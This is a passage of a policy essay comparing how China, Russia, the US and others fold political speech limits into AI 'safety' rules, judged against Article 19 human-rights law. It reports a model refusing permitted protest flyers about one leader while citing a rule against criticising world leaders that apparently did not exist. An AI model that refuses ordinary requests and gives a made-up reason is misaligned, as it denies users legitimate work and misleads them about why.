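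China's standard lists harm to the national image among the same 31 risks as violence and invasion of privacy, and applies one pass mark to the whole list. One objection is that a model can therefore earn marks for safety by repeating the government's position. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the score is political, and they may trust the political part because they have good reason to trust the rest.

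A company could easily publish one score for the national interest and separatism and another for everything else. In CSET's translation of the standard, the test bank must include a minimum number of questions on each risk, so the company already knows which risk each question tests. However, the standard doesn't require it to publish any score.

The political requirements also change with national policy, while most of the others do not. A summit or a quarrel with a neighbouring country can change what counts as harm to the national interest, but leaking a phone number breaches someone's privacy regardless of relations with Japan. Companies must employ people to monitor their services, and those people's duties include keeping up with national policies.

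Critics can blur the distinction too. CSET (2025) describes a 2024 draft of the standard as mainly a way to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the examples it gives include bullying, pornography and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Most governments restrict bullying and copyright infringement in some form, so the description makes ordinary rules sound political, the reverse of the standard's effect. CSET's note on a related draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, is more exact because it names political censorship separately from physical safety.

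### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the Chinese approach can point out that every safety rule rests on values. Countries disagree about privacy, obscenity and hatred, and someone has to set the limits. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, so a developer that trains a model to reject it is following a law about history. Defenders can ask why a European rule about the past should count as safety and a Chinese one as politics.

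A rule against Holocaust denial forbids a false claim that attacks living people. A rule that protects the national image can forbid true statements, and it protects a state. Both rules reflect values, but that doesn't make it equally reasonable to call them "safety" rules.

Definitions alone will not settle whether the word "safety" hides a political choice. Under Zhao's rule of thumb, safety is about whether a system harms its surroundings. A Chinese official could reply that a chatbot's surroundings include the nation. The official would still have to show that a sentence about Taiwan harms the nation, but the standard assumes this harm without requiring anyone to show it.

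A second defence rests on sovereignty. When Reuters asked about American tests of Chinese models, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu said that China's system of AI governance balanced "development and security", according to The Standard. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China also called on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey local law when supplying AI abroad. This principle applies generally, giving Vietnam or India the same right as China to set rules at home.

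Respecting local law is a reasonable principle for deciding whose law applies. But it would let two neighbouring countries demand opposite answers about the same island, and a government's right to demand an answer does not make that answer accurate or harmless. China's restrictions also reach people abroad through downloaded models. A developer in Brazil can choose not to use one, but the developer's Brazilian users are not subject to Chinese law, so the principle cannot justify giving them Beijing's wording on Taiwan.

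Defenders can also say that the word "safety" hides no political choice here, because the Chinese and Russian texts state their values openly. The Chinese standard lists harm to the national image under the heading of content that violates the "socialist core values", so readers can see that the document is not politically neutral.

Russian officials are even more direct. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that Russia's GigaChat and America's ChatGPT have "a different understanding of good and evil". *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which quotes the remark, traces this thinking to the Moscow protests of 2011 and 2012. It notes that Russia's military doctrine has, since 2014, treated information that undermines patriotic traditions as a military threat. Its author, a specialist in Russian information operations,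 wrote before the July law and expected restrictions on foreign chatbots that the law does not contain. Even so, Russian leaders openly describe the defence of values as a security policy.

This defence works for the texts but not for their results. Russia's decree doesn't specify what a model must say about Crimea, and China's standard doesn't specify what it must say about Taiwan. Most chatbot users will never read either document. They see a filing number or an official status, and the chatbot gives them a slogan as if it were an answer.

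The hardest reply for Western critics to answer is that their own companies make political choices in the name of safety, often without a public rule, while China at least publishes its list of risks. In the Oversight Board's tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five protest flyers requested about Donald Trump but refused three of five about Xi Jinping, with the explanation that it does not produce content criticising world leaders. The Board found no sign of such a rule.

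American critics of these companies have made the same complaint. The free-speech group FIRE uses "Preemptive Safetyism" to mean treating some speech as inherently harmful and blocking it before anyone has produced it. FIRE argues that laws should punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment and leave models free to discuss controversial politics.

A state still has more power than a company to keep an answer from users. A user who wanted the flyer about Xi could get it from another company's model, such as Grok 4 Fast, though people whose school or employer picks the model have less choice. In mainland China, a company that runs a public chatbot must by law uphold socialist values, and its users cannot lawfully get the missing answer from a domestic competitor. This difference is a good reason to worry more about the state's rule, but it does not excuse a company that calls an unexplained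 political refusal a safety measure.

The American government also mixes the two subjects. NIST warned in its release on DeepSeek that "security shortcomings and censorship" might endanger developers, consumers and US national security. A State Department spokesperson later said that Chinese AI was "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", as reported in Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. But NIST's release reports the political result under its own heading, apart from the tests on hacking and misuse, so a reader who distrusts that result can ignore it and still use the others. The single Chinese pass mark doesn't allow this.

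### The human-rights test

International law has a test for limits on speech. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, regardless of frontiers. A state may limit this right only by law, only for an aim listed in the article, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, explains these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The committee's comments are authoritative but do not bind states.

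A state that controls how a chatbot answers a question, such as one about Taiwan, limits the rights of both the person seeking information and the company imparting it. This is true even though the model has no rights of its own and the comment is older than today's chatbots.

The second risk in the Chinese standard covers harm to national security, the national interest and the national image, and is a good clause to test.

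**Lawful basis.** A restriction must be public, and precise enough for people to know what they may do. It may not give officials unlimited discretion. The clause has a public legal basis, because the published Interim Measures contain almost the same words. But neither text defines the national interest or the national image, and the Hangzhou company that spent months guessing why its model had failed evidently could not tell what the rules required. The clause is probably too vague to meet this condition.

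The legitimate aims listed in Article 19 are protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. The national interest and the national image are not on the list. Nor does the national image count as the reputation of "others", because the UN Human Rights Committee takes that word to mean people, individually or as members of a community. The Committee also says that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. The part of the clause about the national image therefore lacks a legitimate aim.

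**Necessity and proportionality.** National security is a permitted aim, but the state must identify a precise threat, show a "direct and immediate connection" between the words and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The clause could meet these conditions if a company used it to stop a model from helping someone sabotage a power grid, but hardly if the company used it to stop the model from saying that Taiwan elects its own president. Beijing might answer that separatism grows slowly and that a government can't wait until the danger is immediate, but a test that accepted this argument would permit nearly every restriction, because almost any criticism could be the start of a slow decline. A less intrusive rule could let the model give the facts and add the government's position.

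The committee is strict by international standards. It rejects any "margin of appreciation", the leeway the European Court of Human Rights gives governments to judge their own circumstances. A more lenient court might accept a broader view of security, but it would still have to explain how a country's image fits a list that doesn't mention it.

### Which states does the test bind?

China, whose clause fails, is not fully bound by the covenant, which it signed on 5 October 1998 but has never ratified. Human Rights Watch's *China Ratify Key International Human Rights Treaty* (2013) explained that a government that has only signed does not have to uphold all of the treaty's protections. Yet China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights* calls the treaty "one of the most important legal instruments on human rights" that the UN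 has produced.

Most of the other states discussed here are bound by the covenant. NUS Centre for International Law's *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists 175 parties as of March 2026, including Vietnam, which acceded in 1982, but not Malaysia. Russia, India, Turkey, Japan, South Korea, the United States and every EU member state are also parties. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not. Taiwan cannot join because it is not in the UN, but it has made the covenant part of its own law.

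Ratifying the covenant does not always give it much force in national courts. When the United States ratified, it declared that the covenant's main articles would not by themselves give people a claim in American courts. India declared that it would apply the limits on speech in line with its own constitution, which allows restrictions to protect "friendly relations with foreign States". Article 19 of the covenant does not list that ground. The phrase in India's platform rules is therefore constitutional in India but hard to justify under the covenant, unless a quarrel with another state also threatens security or public order.

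Russia's values clause conflicts with the committee's comment. Under the comment, a limit that protects morals must not rest on principles from a single tradition, and the covenant does not permit a general ban on mistaken opinions about the past. In 1996 the committee did accept a French conviction for Holocaust denial, because it protected Jewish people from antisemitism. Moscow could reply that its clause bans nothing, since a developer that fails to meet it only loses privileges. The committee partly addressed this point in the comment when it warned that governments should not use subsidies to media in ways that impede free expression. Applying that warning to AI models would be a modest extension.

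The covenant does not bind companies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not law, but they call on companies to respect human rights. The Oversight Board cites the principle that a company facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour those rights. That principle would apply to an AI developer if the government in Beijing or Abu Dhabi asked it to change an answer.

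### Six jurisdictions compared

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) also used human-rights law as their benchmark in *That Violates My Policies*, a report for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They scored six jurisdictions on how well their rules protect speech that people produce or receive through generative AI, with higher scores meaning more protection. The rules covered elections and political content, hate speech, defamation, explicit material and copyright. They also considered measures that support expression, such as teaching people to use AI.

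| Jurisdiction | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% | Strong constitutional protection; a patchwork of state laws on matters such as political deepfakes |
| European Union | 91.3% | Strong rights in principle; broad hate-speech rules and a vague idea of "systemic risk" |
| Brazil | 85.8% | Strong constitutional protection; recent moves towards intervention |
| South Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation law, which also affects AI content |
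| India | 58.5% | No dedicated AI law; a risk of excessive removal and selective enforcement |
| China | 12.0% | Ideological requirements, advance censorship and political oversight |

China's score is so far below the others that no plausible change in the weighting would move it from last place. The 2.5-point difference between the United States and the EU means much less. The think tank's staff wrote the chapters on those two, while outside specialists wrote the other four, including Ge Chen on China. The think tank exists to promote free speech, so it may value light regulation more than someone worried mainly about hatred or fraud would.

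The comparison doesn't measure how governments treat foreign policy. A country can score highly because it forbids little, but still judge models' politics when it buys them or tests a rival's models. The American score also predates the budget office's December 2025 memo on neutral models. The study didn't cover Russia, Vietnam or Turkey.

A separate ranking of eight models gives some support to the complaint about Western companies. It scored each company on its policies, its openness about training and its model's answers to 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Grok 4 came first with only 65.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came last with 21.9%. These percentages can't be compared with the country scores because the criteria differ. No company disclosed its training data or how it rewards answers during training, and the companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague. Even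 a company in a country with very permissive speech law can therefore be secretive about its own limits.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think companies' design choices largely explain the differences between models' answers, because the training data probably varies little. This is doubtful for the two Chinese models. China's rules exclude any source with too much prohibited content from training, so these models' training text may differ in the areas that matter here.

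### Five questions for any requirement

The human-rights test is hard to apply, and some parts require a lawyer. Buyers, journalists and users can learn a good deal by asking five simpler questions.

1. **Is there an identifiable victim?** A leaked address harms the person who lives there. With the national image, it is much harder to name anyone whom the answer hurts.
2. **Does the rule survive a change of country?** Swap the country, as in the experiments on protest requests, and see whether the rule still applies. The comparison has to be fair: a model that worries about arrests in Beijing should be compared on a city where protest is just as dangerous.
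3. **Is the expected answer true?** If the rule requires a disputed claim, or penalises an accurate one, it protects something other than the reader's knowledge.
4. **Is the rule published?** This includes the test questions and the basis for marking.
5. **Can a user see and contest its effect?** A visible refusal gives the user something to complain about, but a template answer may not.

A good rule need not pass all five. Privacy rules make models withhold true information, and a developer has sound reasons not to publish every question it uses to test for help with biological weapons. Without these rules, someone would get hurt. A rule that suppresses true information that would hurt no one is much harder to defend, and so is a secret rule that protects only one country.

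The table applies the questions to five requirements as their texts and published results stood at the start of December 2026.

| Requirement | Victim? | Survives a change of country? | Expected answer true? | Published? | Can a user see and contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national-image clause | No | No, it protects China's image | Not always; an accurate answer can fail | The clause, but not companies' test questions or scores | Users can complain, but get no notice that a rule shaped an answer |
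| Russia's values clause | For a few values, such as life and dignity | No, the values are Russian by definition | Unknown until the examiner has reference answers | The values; the draft also provides for publishing test tasks | Users could learn a model's status, but not how the test affected an answer |
| CAISI's narrative score | Only readers misled by a false claim | No, the results include no matching test of Washington's claims | Often, but some items may concern sovereignty | The method and scores, but not the full set of questions | It changes no answers; outsiders can dispute the score but not check every flag |
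| US neutrality rules for purchased models | Only people misled by a wrong or slanted answer | Mostly; the general wording would suit any country | Yes on facts; no set answer on opinions | Yes, but a draft clause would allow secret tests | Agency users can report an answer |
| A company's refusal to criticise a leader | Perhaps a protester for a flyer; nobody for a limerick | Not for several of the models tested | The model gives no answer, and its stated reason may be false | General policies only | The refusal is visible, but the reason is unreliable |

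China's clause does worst. The standard requires companies to accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them, which is more than users of some Western models get. But people can only complain about a changed answer if they notice the change. Publication is also incomplete. In December 2025, CSET had not found public full texts of two related standards, on labelling and training data, which China had issued in final form that April.

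The American neutrality rules do best, though some readers may know the order mainly as an attack on diversity programmes. The order's demand for truthful answers would be defensible in any country, but its choice of diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of "ideological dogma" was plainly political. The good result also covers only the wording, not how officials use it. A government that tested contractors with secret questions could enforce a neutral rule in a partisan way without anyone outside knowing.

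CAISI's score and China's clause both fail the second question, though a bad score from CAISI does not by itself keep a model off the market. CAISI could fix most of the problem by also asking the same models about American claims and publishing a sample of both sets of questions. It could keep the rest private so that developers could not train on them.

Refusing to criticise a leader gives the least consistent result. A developer could defend a warning about arrest, or even a refusal, when a user asks for a flyer to hand out in Bangkok, but not when the user asks for a limerick. The defence also requires the model to give the real reason, such as "This could get someone arrested in Thailand", which is a safety warning the user can check and disagree with. The model would mislead the user if it invented a rule against criticising leaders.
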